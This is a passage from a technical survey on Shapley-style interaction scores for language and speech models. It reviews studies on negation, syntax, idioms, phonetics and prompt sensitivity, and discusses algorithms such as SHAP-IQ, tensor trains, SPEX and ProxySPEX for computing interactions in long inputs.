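Good predictions also don't guarantee that the scored sets are the ones that matter. For the AND of three tokens, Faith-Shap has the smallest possible error under its own weights, but it gives every pair a score of 1/2 even though no pair has any effect without the third token. In the test, this mistake would show up only as prediction errors, such as 1/6 on each version that keeps two tokens. In a long text with many weaker effects, a small average error could hide the same mistake.

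## What the scores have shown about how models use language

No one has a list of the interactions that a language model uses, so researchers who apply interaction scores to ordinary text and speech look for patterns that linguistics predicts: negation in film reviews, grammar in encyclopedia sentences, idioms, and the influence of neighbouring speech sounds on each other. Early studies scored a few hand-picked sentences, and later ones averaged scores over a corpus. The scores themselves also changed, and the largest studies don't compute the original Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STII).

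### Hand-picked examples from 2020

Dhamdhere and colleagues took their first text examples from a convolutional network, an older and simpler design than today's language models, which scores film reviews for sentiment. They ran the index on a hundred test reviews and picked out word pairs with large scores. STII's scores add up to the total change in output, so each score can be given as a share of that total:

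| Text | Pair's share | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed | 0.778 | negation |
| Watching these eccentrics is both inspiring and pure joy | 0.1 | "both" strengthens "inspiring" |
| A crisp psychological drama (and) a fascinating little thriller | 0.48 | "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review |
| With three excellent principal singers, a youthful and good-looking diva | −0.224 | complementarity |
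| Australian actor/director John Polson … make a terrific effort | −0.545 | praise in the third person counts for less |

In "won't be disappointed", one pair of words accounts for 78% of the change, and all the single words and other pairs together account for the rest. The researchers said a sentiment network must have this interaction.

Their other explanations are less secure. In "A crisp", the adjective interacts with an article that has almost no effect by itself, and they interpret the article as marking the start of the review. Moving the phrase to the middle of a review would test this, but they don't report doing so. They call the singers example complementarity because the interaction effect has the opposite sign to the single effects, yet they interpreted the same pattern in their model of house prices as a sign of substitutes. "Substitutes" seems the better name, since two words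 that each raise the score raise it by less together than the sum of their separate effects.

A review has too many words for the exact formula, so Dhamdhere and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to select a few influential words and then applied the formula to those. A word with no effect on its own can pass this filter, because its Integrated Gradients score includes part of its joint effects with other words. But if a word has joint effects of opposite sign with two other words, they may cancel, and the filter may drop it.

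The examples show that such interactions occur in this network, but not how often it handles negation correctly, because the researchers chose the sentences for their interesting scores. A developer would have to check every negated review to find out whether the network "needs fixing".

The same paper covers QANet, a 2018 model that answers questions by marking a span of words in a passage. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacts with "percent" in the passage, and in another, "total touchdowns" interacts with the same phrase in the passage. Earlier analyses of this task examined whether a model ignored important question words, but they couldn't identify which passage words the question words matched, as a pair score can.

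### From sentences to a corpus

A few examples can't establish a general pattern, so later work averaged over many sentences. In 2020, Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez studied interactions in LSTM language models (*LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-up*). Singhvi and colleagues, including Saphra, write that the earlier results led them to expect stronger interactions between words that are closer in the structure of the sentence.

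In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2025), Singhvi, Misra and colleagues tested this on two transformers. GPT-2 (2019) is an autoregressive model, which predicts the next token from those before it. BERT (2018) is a masked model, which predicts a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. Both are now historical models, and the researchers warn that their specific results may not hold for larger ones.

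The text came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers cut each sentence to at most 20 tokens, converted the model's raw outputs to probabilities, and estimated the interaction of token pairs by sampling random orders. They then compared the scores with each pair's position in the sentence, its grammatical relation, and whether it belonged to an idiom.

### A score without a sign or a total

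Singhvi and colleagues define the score for tokens A and B as

‖φ(∅) − φ(A) − φ(B) + φ(A, B)‖ / ‖φ(∅)‖.

Here φ(A) is the output after ablating A, and φ(∅) is the output with nothing ablated. Each is a vector with one entry for every possible next token. The double bars denote the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The numerator is the length of the pair's joint effect on all possible next tokens. Because a length is never negative, it doesn't show whether the effect is synergy or redundancy, and the scores don't add up to the total change in output.

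A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the pair accounts for half of anything, and a score can exceed 1. Suppose the model predicts one token with certainty when A and B are both present or both absent, and another token with certainty when only one is present. The joint effect is then 2 for the first token and −2 for the second, which gives a score of 2.8.

Dividing by the length of the original output gives higher scores when the model is less certain to begin with. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest thinly over many others, the output vector has a length of about 0.9. If it gives 100 tokens a probability of 0.01 each, the length is 0.1, so the same joint effect would score nine times higher.

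In an appendix to the study's 2024 preprint, Singhvi and colleagues found that interaction scores in the multilingual masked model XLM-RoBERTa were higher where the model's prediction error was higher. They took this as evidence that interactions increase with uncertainty. But the division in the score's formula also raises scores where error is higher, so it may explain part of the correlation.

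In the published paper, φ(A) is a weighted sum of the changes in output from adding A to different contexts. Adding an empty A changes nothing, so φ(∅) would be zero, and so would the score's denominator. The accompanying text describes the denominator as the length of the output for the whole sequence without ablations, so φ has to stand for outputs here. How much each context counts is still unclear, because the preprint gives Shapley's weights for single tokens, while the published paper gives the number of subsets of each size. A score called STII therefore may not use the context weights of the original index.

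### Distance

Singhvi and colleagues measured how interaction scores in GPT-2 and BERT vary with the distance between the two tokens of a pair and with the distance from the pair to the token the model was predicting. In both models, average scores fell steadily as either distance grew from one to six positions. Judging by the scale of their plots, the averages lie roughly between 0.48 and 0.62 for GPT-2 and between 0.21 and 0.28 for BERT.

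The researchers conclude that the models treat distant context more like a bag of words, an unordered collection in which each word contributes separately. The direction of the result supports this conclusion, but the decline is gradual. Even the lowest averages are about three quarters of the highest, so the result doesn't show that the interactions disappear.

A distant word may also interact less because it has less effect on the output. Suppose two nearby tokens each change the output by 0.5 and have a joint effect of 0.2, while two distant ones each change it by 0.05 and have a joint effect of 0.02. The distant pair's score is a tenth as large, although its joint effect is just as large relative to its separate effects. The score doesn't adjust for the size of the separate effects, so a lower score could mean either that the distant words have less influence or that their effects are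 more additive.

The difference between the models also has more than one possible explanation. In the preprint, the researchers interpreted BERT's lower scores as a sign that it combines words more linearly. But BERT sees words on both sides of its target, which may make it more certain, and greater certainty lowers the score by increasing its denominator.

### Grammar

Singhvi and colleagues measured how close two words are grammatically by counting the links between them in a dependency tree, which connects each word to the word it modifies or depends on. In "the old dog barked", "old" is linked directly to "dog". "The" and "old" are also next to each other, but the path between them runs through "dog", so their syntactic distance is two.

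Words that belong together usually stand close together, so position could easily produce a false result. The researchers therefore grouped pairs that had the same distance between the two tokens and the same distance from the predicted token. Within each group, they computed the Spearman correlation between grammatical distance and interaction strength. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that grammatically closer pairs tend to have stronger interactions.

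They report only correlations that passed a significance test, with a threshold of p < 0.05:

| | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with a reported correlation, out of 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Negative | 15 | 5 |
| Positive | 0 | 5 |
| Range | −0.09 to −0.05 | −0.09 to +0.04 |

The relation in GPT-2 is consistent but weak, although the researchers call it a "strong correlation" in their introduction. The 15 values average −0.07, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in ranks. If two pairs had the same positions but different syntactic distances, the syntactically closer pair would have the higher score roughly 52 times in 100.

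A statistically significant correlation can still be very small. A correlation of 0.05 passes the usual significance test with about 1,500 pairs, and one of 0.02 passes with about 10,000. The test also assumes independent observations, but pairs from the same sentence share words and context, so the p-values are probably too low.

For BERT, the direction of the correlation between syntactic distance and interaction strength varies. Part of this could come from words that the models split into pieces. The researchers gave overlapping tokens a syntactic distance of zero, the smallest possible. In their appendix on XLM-RoBERTa, pieces of the same word had weaker interactions than other neighbouring tokens. If the same is true in BERT, its word pieces have low scores at the smallest distance, which pushes the correlation upwards.

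The published findings suggest that GPT-2 has a weak tendency to combine grammatically related words less additively than other words. They are much weaker evidence that interactions encode sentence structure, because the scores would be of little help in reconstructing a dependency tree.

### Idioms

Idioms offer a more direct test of whether the models combine words additively. The meaning of "break a leg" is not the sum of the usual meanings of its words. If the models represent this, pairs of words within an idiom should interact more than other pairs the same distance apart.

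Singhvi and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find two kinds of multiword expression. The words in strong expressions, such as "close call", change their meaning, while those in weak expressions, such as "near miss", keep their meanings but often occur together. In both GPT-2 and BERT, token pairs within either kind of expression scored above the average for all pairs, and pairs in strong expressions scored higher than pairs in weak ones. These differences held across distances and were larger when the predicted token was near.

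The comparison with weak expressions matters because the words in familiar phrases might interact more just because the phrases are used often. The researchers argue that frequency can't explain the whole effect, since both kinds of expression occur in similar patterns. But they didn't match individual expressions for frequency or for how well one word predicts the other. If "close call" is more common than "near miss", for example, that could explain part of the difference.

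The unsigned score also doesn't show whether an interaction is synergy or redundancy. An idiom should produce synergy if the model needs all its words to recognise the special meaning, and redundancy if a few of them suffice. For example, "kick the" may be enough for a model to predict "bucket". A natural extension of the study would be to compute signed scores for a chosen next token, which could separate these cases.

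In the appendix to their preprint, Singhvi and colleagues report that the pieces of a rare word interact weakly in XLM-RoBERTa in English, German and Turkish, even though the word's meaning depends on having all of them. They suggest that the remaining pieces make a missing one easy to guess, so restoring it adds little information, whereas idioms often consist of common words that take on a new meaning together.

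### What changed between the two versions

The published study reverses one of the main conclusions of its own preprint. These are the differences that matter for text:

| | 2024 preprint | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Longest input | 50 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Grammar in GPT-2 | all significant correlations negative, but weaker than BERT's | all significant correlations negative |
| Grammar in BERT | all significant correlations negative, and stronger than GPT-2's | five negative, five positive |
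| Idioms in GPT-2 | above average at larger distances | above average across distances |
| Idioms in BERT | above average across distances | above average across distances |
| Model said to use grammar more | BERT | GPT-2 |

The preprint is not fully consistent about GPT-2. Its introduction says the masked model shows a strong correlation with grammar and the autoregressive model does not, but its results section says every significant correlation is negative. If the results section is right, GPT-2 had the expected tendency in both versions, and the reversal concerns which model had it more strongly and whether BERT had it consistently.

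The published paper gives no reason for the change. It could come from the shorter inputs or from differences in how accurately the researchers estimated the scores. A pair in a 20-token text has 262,144 possible contexts, while a pair in a 50-token text has about 280 trillion, so a sample of the same size covers a much smaller share of the longer text's contexts. Errors in a vector also tend to make it longer, so noisy estimates raise the scores as well as scattering them. To find the cause, someone would have to rerun both models with the same code and change only the input length.

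The preprint and the published version report opposite results, but the researchers present both as agreeing with the same study by Saphra and Lopez. In the preprint, they expected negative correlations because of that study, and they interpreted BERT's stronger negative correlations as a sign of hierarchical structure. In the published version, they cite the study as evidence that autoregressive models handle syntax more consistently. Because they could fit opposite results to the same study, agreement with it adds little support to either result.

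The findings common to both versions are more dependable: interactions weaken with distance, GPT-2's significant correlations with grammar are negative, and idioms in BERT have higher scores than other pairs. The general claim about autoregressive and masked models is less dependable because the study has only one model of each kind. GPT-2 and BERT also differ in their training text and in how they divide words into tokens, so even a stable difference between them couldn't be attributed to the training objective.

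Jumelet and Zuidema's test on RoBERTa doesn't settle the question, because they scored a model fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are acceptable, not one that predicts words.

### Speech

Singhvi and colleagues also applied the score to Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech-recognition model. They could make a more specific prediction for speech because phonetics describes in some detail how neighbouring sounds affect each other. The position of the mouth during a vowel depends heavily on the surrounding consonants, so a listener often needs to hear them to identify the vowel. Many consonants are easier to identify on their own.

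A recording has no tokens with clear boundaries, so the researchers aligned it automatically with its sequence of sounds. They averaged the interactions between consecutive slices of audio around each transition from one sound to the next, and they replaced ablated slices with silence. Since the slices were always neighbours, distance could not explain the differences in their interactions. The published results come from 198 recordings, about 20 minutes in total.

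As expected, the 2025 study by Singhvi and colleagues found higher scores at transitions between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants. Consonants that resemble vowels, such as the first sound of "universe", also tended to interact more with their neighbours than consonants such as "p", which briefly block the airflow. Voiced consonants usually scored higher than their unvoiced counterparts, though "s" and "z" had similar scores.

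The preprint reached the same main conclusions with different alignment software, which makes them more convincing than the comparison of grammar in GPT-2 and BERT. Both versions had exceptions. In the preprint, "w" had unusually weak interactions for a vowel-like consonant, and in the published chart, "g" has an unusually high score. The boundaries between sounds are also uncertain because the mouth moves continuously from one to the next.

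### When the wording of a prompt changes

Newer work suggests that a pair's interaction can depend heavily on details unrelated to meaning, whereas the earlier studies treat it as a property of how the model processes a sentence. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 50 open language models, including Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. They used Möbius coefficients rather than STII, separated AND effects from OR effects as Lou and colleagues did, and measured each effect on the log-odds of the correct answer.

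In one of their examples, the question is which animal does not lay eggs, and the options are chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt, with the question unchanged, switched a model's choice from the correct option, dogs, to chickens. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" together barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the model lost an interaction that included the negation.

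In their main experiment, Qin and colleagues used questions from two multiple-choice tests, ARC and MMLU. Each question appeared in five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They replaced words in the question and options with a mask token but never masked the template. They then rescaled the effects within each prompt and kept those with a magnitude above 0.1 in at least one of the two templates being compared.

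If an effect is a in one template and b in the other, its sensitivity is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2).

This measure is zero if the effect stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles, and 2 if its sign changes. The average over all effects ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is large, since if every effect kept its sign, it would mean that effects typically differed between templates by a factor of more than four.

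When changing the template changed a model's answer, about half of the effects reversed sign. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and stayed between half and double their original size. Most effects were unstable by this standard even when the answer stayed the same. The effects add up to the model's output for the whole prompt, so an answer can stay the same if large changes cancel out. It can also stay the same while its log-odds change, as long as it remains the most probable option.

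Models were less sensitive when they were larger, had been fine-tuned on instructions, or had worked examples in the prompt. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of theirs, even when the number of active parameters was similar. For most models, the first worked example reduced sensitivity the most. The researchers found the same patterns on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased or reordered instructions.

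Effects involving few words were more stable than those involving many, and all four factors mainly stabilised the former. Qin and colleagues conclude that complex patterns are difficult for models to represent reliably. Part of the instability could instead come from the arithmetic. A Möbius coefficient for s words adds and subtracts 2ˢ outputs, so independent random errors in those outputs grow by a factor of 2^(s/2), which is 2 for a pair and 32 for ten words. Coefficients for large sets would therefore look unstable even if the model's outputs all varied equally. The researchers' rescaling and their division into AND and OR effects change the exact numbers but don't remove this problem.

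STII should amplify such errors less at k = 2, because a pair score averages discrete derivatives that each contain only four outputs. The study doesn't measure how stable STII scores are in practice, but it gives a reason to repeat any analysis with the prompt in several formats before describing an interaction as part of how a model understands the question.

### Interactions between features inside a model

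In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) applied this kind of analysis to features inside Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B instead of to tokens. They obtained the features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they removed subsets of the 16 most active features and measured a behaviour such as choosing the correct verb form.

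They fitted a model that adds up single-feature effects and measured the share of the variation it failed to explain, rather than computing STII. In the main comparison of six behaviours in the three models, the median share ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%. For subject-verb agreement, it was 2.4% to 3.7%. Adding the effects of pairs improved the predicted ranking of feature combinations in all 18 cases, raising the average correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

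Ma and colleagues got these small shares by removing only a few internal features, usually late in the network, while leaving the text intact, so the results don't show that tokens combine almost additively. The unexplained share was often much larger in earlier layers. For factual prompts in Mistral-7B, it was 27% at layer 8 and 6% at layer 24.

Interactions were also stronger when the researchers added features to change a model's behaviour. They tested combinations of 16 such changes to Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions. The individual effects of these changes left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including interactions between pairs still left 39%.

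## Computing interactions in long inputs

The studies of language models mostly used short texts. Real prompts often have hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each additional token doubles the computation needed for exact scores.

For an arbitrary model, an exact score needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ versions of a text with n tokens. That is 1,048,576 model calls for 20 tokens and over a billion for 30, which would take about twelve days at 1,000 calls a second. The number of scores also grows with the length of the text, though more slowly. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so reporting every triple would be hard even if the model calls took no time.

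### Sampling random orders

STII is an average over token orders, so the simplest estimate averages over a random sample of them. At k = 2, each order gives one discrete derivative for every pair of tokens. Computing these derivatives requires running the model on each opening stretch of the order, both alone and with each later token added separately. This takes 211 model calls per order for 20 tokens and 500,501 for 1,000.

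The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many calls. Effects that need many tokens are the hardest to estimate. Suppose a 20-token text contains an AND of ten tokens. A given pair of the ten gets the whole effect of 1 in an average of one order out of 45, and nothing in the others. To estimate the pair's average of 0.022 to within about 10%, an analyst needs about 4,400 orders, or 928,000 calls, which is almost as many as running the model on every version of the text.

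Checking that the scores add up won't reveal that the sample is too small, because STII's scores add up within every single order.

### Using each output for every score

*SHAP-IQ* (2023) uses each model output to estimate every interaction score, whereas sampling random orders uses each output for only a few pairs. Any interaction index is a weighted sum of outputs, so the analyst can estimate a score by drawing versions of the input at random, multiplying each output by its weight in the sum, dividing by the probability of drawing that version, and averaging the results.

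For the pair in "not bad", the weights are +1 for the empty and full texts and −1 for the two single words. If each version has a probability of 1/4, the draws give these estimates:

| Version drawn | Output | Estimate | Estimate if every output is 10 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| not | −0.1 | 0.4 | −39.6 |
| bad | −0.6 | 2.4 | −37.6 |
| not, bad | 0.3 | 1.2 | 41.2 |
| Average | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

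Both columns average to the correct joint effect, but a small sample from the last column would be useless. Thies and colleagues note that this estimator's variance grows with the square of the outputs' magnitude. Subtracting v(∅) from every output before estimating removes the constant, but not the variation between versions.

They also prove a bound on the variance of estimates of the older Shapley interaction index (SII). The theorem assumes that every number of kept tokens is equally likely, and it doesn't cover STII. For sets of s tokens, with s at least 2, in an input of n tokens, the bound is proportional to nˢ⁻¹ divided by the number of calls. Keeping the bound the same when the input grows from 20 tokens to 1,000 therefore takes 50 times as many calls for pairs and 2,500 times as many for triples.

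### Fitting the scores by regression

To estimate the scores by regression, the analyst runs the model on a sample of versions of the input and finds the scores whose sums best match the outputs. This suits Faith-Shap, whose scores are defined as a best fit. It also helps explain why Faith-Shap needed about a third as many model runs as STII in Tsai and colleagues' test on short reviews.

Adding a constant to every output does not affect the estimated interactions, because the fit includes a constant term. If the model has no interactions among more than k tokens, the error can reach zero. For example, with 20 tokens and k = 2, the fit has 211 unknowns, including the constant, and 211 well-chosen versions of the input determine them all. Any larger interactions act as noise in the fit.

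Long inputs are difficult because the number of unknowns is large. With 1,000 tokens there are 500,501 at k = 2, and ordinary regression needs at least that many model calls. The LASSO, which adds a penalty that pushes most scores to zero, can use fewer calls, but the computer still has to list every pair.

A fitted function with no terms beyond pairs also can't help in choosing between indices, because it contains no interactions among three or more tokens that the indices would divide differently.

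### Scoring only a few tokens

Dhamdhere and colleagues limited the computation by scoring only a few words selected with Integrated Gradients. This filter can drop words whose joint effects cancel. Scoring ten selected words takes only 1,024 model calls, whatever the length of the review.

The analyst must also keep the unselected words either present or absent throughout, and this choice can change the score. If an analyst selects "not" and "bad" from "not bad at all", their joint effect is 1.4 with "at all" present and 1.0 with it absent, whereas STII for the whole text gives 1.13. In an AND of three tokens, if only two are selected, their joint effect is 1 when the third is present and 0 when it is absent. A score of 1 for the pair would not show that the third token is also necessary.

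### Exact scores for models of a special form

Exact computation is fast for some models because their tables of 2ⁿ outputs have a compact form. One such form, the tensor train, gives each token two small matrices, one for when the token is present and one for when it is absent. Multiplying the matrices for a given version of the input, in token order, produces the model's output. For an AND of 20 tokens, each matrix is a single number, 1 for present and 0 for absent, so 40 numbers replace a table of more than a million.

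Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, use this form to compute STII exactly. The index is a weighted sum over all versions, and its weights also form a tensor train. The computer can therefore combine the two states of each token as it moves along the chain, instead of listing the versions. The weights are simple because they depend on a context's size and not on which tokens it contains, so a single running count is enough, as *TT-FSI* points out. (One formula in Hasegawa and Okada's derivation loses this count and gives every context except the empty one a weight of zero. Their starting formula has the correct weights.)

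With enough processors in parallel, the time then grows only with the square of log n. The total work can't fall below the number of scores to report, which is roughly proportional to nᵏ. Hasegawa and Okada also prove that the problem is #P-hard for general tensor networks, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

A language model isn't built as a tensor train, and converting it to one could produce matrices too large to use. For an arbitrary function of 20 tokens, the matrices in the middle of the chain may need 1,024 rows, and for 100 tokens about 10¹⁵. Hasegawa and Okada warn about this exponential growth. An analyst could fit a smaller chain to some of the model's outputs, but the exact scores would then describe the fitted chain rather than the model.

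*TT-FSI* applies the same mathematics to Faith-Shap, but aims to speed up the calculation that follows the model calls. It assumes nothing about the model and requires all 2ⁿ outputs. An existing exact program builds a table with 4ⁿ entries, which for 20 inputs would fill almost nine terabytes. The new method instead keeps two running counts, one for the set receiving a score and one for the larger set whose effect it shares. It processes 20 inputs in under ten seconds and was up to 85 times as fast as the existing program where both could run. Collecting the outputs for 20 inputs would still take about three hours with a language model that takes a hundredth of a second per call.

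### Fewer effects than sets

Computing interactions in long texts is feasible if only a few of the possible interactions matter. A search then needs only enough model calls to find those few, without listing the rest. This assumption is called sparsity, and whether it holds depends on how the function is represented.

An AND of ten tokens has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient. Written with Fourier coefficients, the same function has 1,024. The Fourier coefficient of a set T compares versions that keep an even number of T's tokens with versions that keep an odd number:

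F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S), with S running over all sets of tokens.

This is half the difference between the two average outputs. For the empty set, it is the average output over all versions. In "not bad" the coefficients are −0.1 for the empty set, −0.2 for "not", 0.05 for "bad" and 0.25 for the pair. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the formula that converts them into Möbius coefficients:

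a(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), with T running over all sets that contain S.

For the pair, this gives 4 × 0.25 = 1.0, as before. STII scores follow from the Möbius coefficients in the usual way.

### Eight coefficients for one conjunction

The AND of three tokens shows how different the two descriptions can be:

| Set | Fourier coefficient | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| empty set | 1/8 | 0 |
| each single token | −1/8 | 0 |
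| each pair | 1/8 | 0 |
| all three tokens | −1/8 | 1 |

Ranking sets of tokens by the size of their Fourier coefficients would make seven sets look equally important, although only the full triple produces the output. A set with a large Fourier coefficient is therefore not necessarily minimal.

Converting the coefficients solves this only if the search has found all eight. If the search misses the triple's coefficient, the conversion gives each pair a Möbius coefficient of 1/2 and each single token −1/4, with a constant of 1/8. These are the Faith-Banzhaf scores of the AND, and they include three pair effects that don't exist.

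Larger conjunctions have more Fourier coefficients, and each one is smaller. An AND of ten tokens has 1,024 of them, each about 0.001 in size, so a noisy estimate can easily miss them.

### Group testing for Möbius coefficients

Since a conjunction is simple in Möbius form, it seems natural to search for Möbius coefficients directly. *Learning to Understand* (Kang et al., 2024) does this with ideas from group testing, which began as a way to screen many blood samples with few tests by testing mixtures of samples.

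Suppose a model's output on a 1,000-token text depends on an AND of three unknown tokens. Ablating a group of tokens from the full text changes the output exactly when the group contains at least one of the three. A binary search can therefore find one of them in ten calls, by ablating half the text, then half of whichever half contains one of the three, and so on. Repeating the search on the rest of the text, with that token left in place, finds another, so about 30 calls are enough to find all three.

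Real outputs contain many effects at once, and the small ones act as noise in the measurements. Kang and colleagues report that the 2024 algorithm fails in practice because Möbius coefficients amplify noise. A Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs, so independent errors partly cancel. The group's next method, SPEX, therefore searches for Fourier coefficients and converts them afterwards.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

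SPEX decides which versions of the text to run before it sees any output. With its usual settings, it works like this:

1. Give every token a random label of eight zeros and ones. Eight on-off switches have 256 settings. For each setting, keep a token if its label has a 1 for an odd number of the switches that are on, and run the model.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs, which gives 256 totals. Each Fourier coefficient of the full function enters exactly one total, determined by the labels of its tokens.
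3. Repeat this with chosen groups of tokens flipped from kept to ablated or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign when the flipped group contains an odd number of its tokens, so the pattern of signs identifies its set.
4. Subtract each identified coefficient from the totals it enters. This may leave another one alone in its total, so search again until nothing new appears.

The flips must be chosen so that the signs identify the set of tokens. To find one token among 1,000, an analyst could number the tokens in binary and, for each digit, flip all tokens with a 1 in that place. The ten signs would give the token's number. With this method, however, different sets of several tokens could give the same signs. SPEX avoids this for sets of up to five tokens by taking its flips from a BCH code, which engineers use to correct errors in digital messages. It can also identify a set of three tokens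 when two of the signs are wrong.

The whole procedure runs with three independent sets of labels. If 80 coefficients are large, a given one has about a 73% chance of being the only large one in its total for one set of labels, and about a 98% chance for at least one of the three.

Kang and colleagues give these numbers of model calls for the usual setting and for a cheaper one with four switches:

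| Number of inputs | Four switches | Eight switches |
|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 1,344 | 21,504 |
| 93–215 | 1,968 | 31,488 |
| 467–973 | 2,448 | 39,168 |
| 974–1,992 | 2,688 | 43,008 |

The length of the text makes surprisingly little difference. Below 15 inputs, though, the usual setting takes more calls than running every version once.

### How well SPEX predicts the model

To test SPEX, the researchers used film reviews, with words as units, and a small sentiment model called DistilBERT. They compared predicted and actual outputs on 10,000 random versions of each review. The measure is R², the share of the variation in output that the scores explain. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. LIME, in the second column, scores single words only:

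| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf, k = 2 | Faith-Shap, k = 2 | STII, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.30 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | – | – | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | – | – |

STII did worst of the interaction indices. Raising k to 3 improved its R² to 0.81 for the shortest reviews but gave −710.85 for those with 16 to 31 words. Sampling error is a likely cause, since the researchers estimated STII with SVARM-IQ, a refinement of the sampling in *SHAP-IQ*. A version of a review that keeps 12 words contains 220 triples, and the prediction adds up the errors in all of them. The index also puts much of its weight on texts with few words left, while the test uses texts that keep about half their words.

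On two question-answering tasks with Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from 2024, the researchers gave up on estimating STII after more than thirty minutes. SPEX explained less of the variation on these tasks than in the reviews. For questions with 64 to 127 sentences of context, its R² was 0.63, compared with 0.53 for LIME. For passages of 512 to 1,023 words, SPEX scored 0.55 and LIME 0.46.

For the longest reviews, SPEX found 82 coefficients on average, far fewer than the number of words, and these explained most of the variation in the outputs (R² = 0.71). The R² is better evidence of sparsity than the count, because a method with 768 totals can't return thousands of coefficients. The other 29% of the variation is unexplained and could come from many small effects.

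The test also covers only a narrow range of texts. When each of 1,000 words has an even chance of being kept, nearly every version keeps between 450 and 550. The full review is more than 30 standard deviations above the average of 500, so a high R² doesn't guarantee that the scores correctly explain the output a user sees. If an effect requires 20 particular words together, only about one version in a million would contain them all, so the effect could determine the output for the full review without changing the scores or the R².

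In a removal test, the researchers started from the full text and removed the words or sentences that each method predicted would change the output most. On all three tasks, removing those identified by SPEX changed the output more than removing those identified by the single-input methods. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX did about as well as the pair methods.

### The comparison with human annotations

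HotpotQA, one of the question-answering tasks, has an apparent answer key in the sentences that people marked as those a reader needs to answer each question. The examples Kang and colleagues used had at most three marked sentences each. For each method, they averaged the share of marked sentences in each of the ten most important interactions. SPEX scored higher than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at k = 3 for every number of model calls. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important three-sentence interaction was exactly the marked set.

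Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, question this evidence, although Yu also worked on SPEX. They object that the annotations are a flat set, while SPEX reports logical combinations. (They call it a set of words, but the SPEX paper describes sentences.) They also note that nobody reviewed the outputs interactively and that the tests covered only a few datasets.

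Their main objection is sound. Suppose one model can answer only if it has all three marked sentences, and another can answer from any one of them. The annotations are the same for both models, and the Fourier coefficients of every nonempty set have the same size, 1/8, and can differ only in sign. A ranking that uses the size of the coefficients therefore gives both models the same score in this comparison.

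The averaging also doesn't check whether any interaction contains everything the model needs, because an interaction that consists of one marked sentence gets a perfect score. The marked sentences are those a person would need, but a language model may already know part of the answer.

Sanchez and Yu add that SPEX hasn't led to tested ways of improving a model's reasoning. The SPEX paper does contain one small intervention. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B a version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track and nobody should pull the lever. The model answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the prompt's last sentence, which warns of physical strain from pulling the lever. When the researchers deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This supports the scores for that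 prompt, though it tests the effect of a whole sentence and not a particular interaction.

### Fitting decision trees first

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reach similar accuracy with about a tenth of the model calls. Their method runs the model on random versions of the text and trains decision trees to predict the model's output. Each tree branches on which tokens are present, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The method then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on image captions.

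In the tests, the method made between two and eight times n log₂ n calls, or roughly 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word review. Across four datasets, its predictions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a LASSO with single inputs only. It was about three times as fast as SPEX on the reviews and five times as fast on captions with the image model CLIP. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in calls because training the trees also takes time.

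Trees work well when important large sets have important subsets. To check whether they do, the researchers listed the sets with the largest coefficients that SPEX had found in 20 examples from each of two tasks. When they removed one token at a time from each set, the smaller set was also on the list more than 80% of the time. One-token sets inflate this rate, because removing their only token leaves the empty set, which is nearly always on the list. A list of only single tokens and the empty set would score 100% without containing any interactions.

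### Which interactions trees can miss

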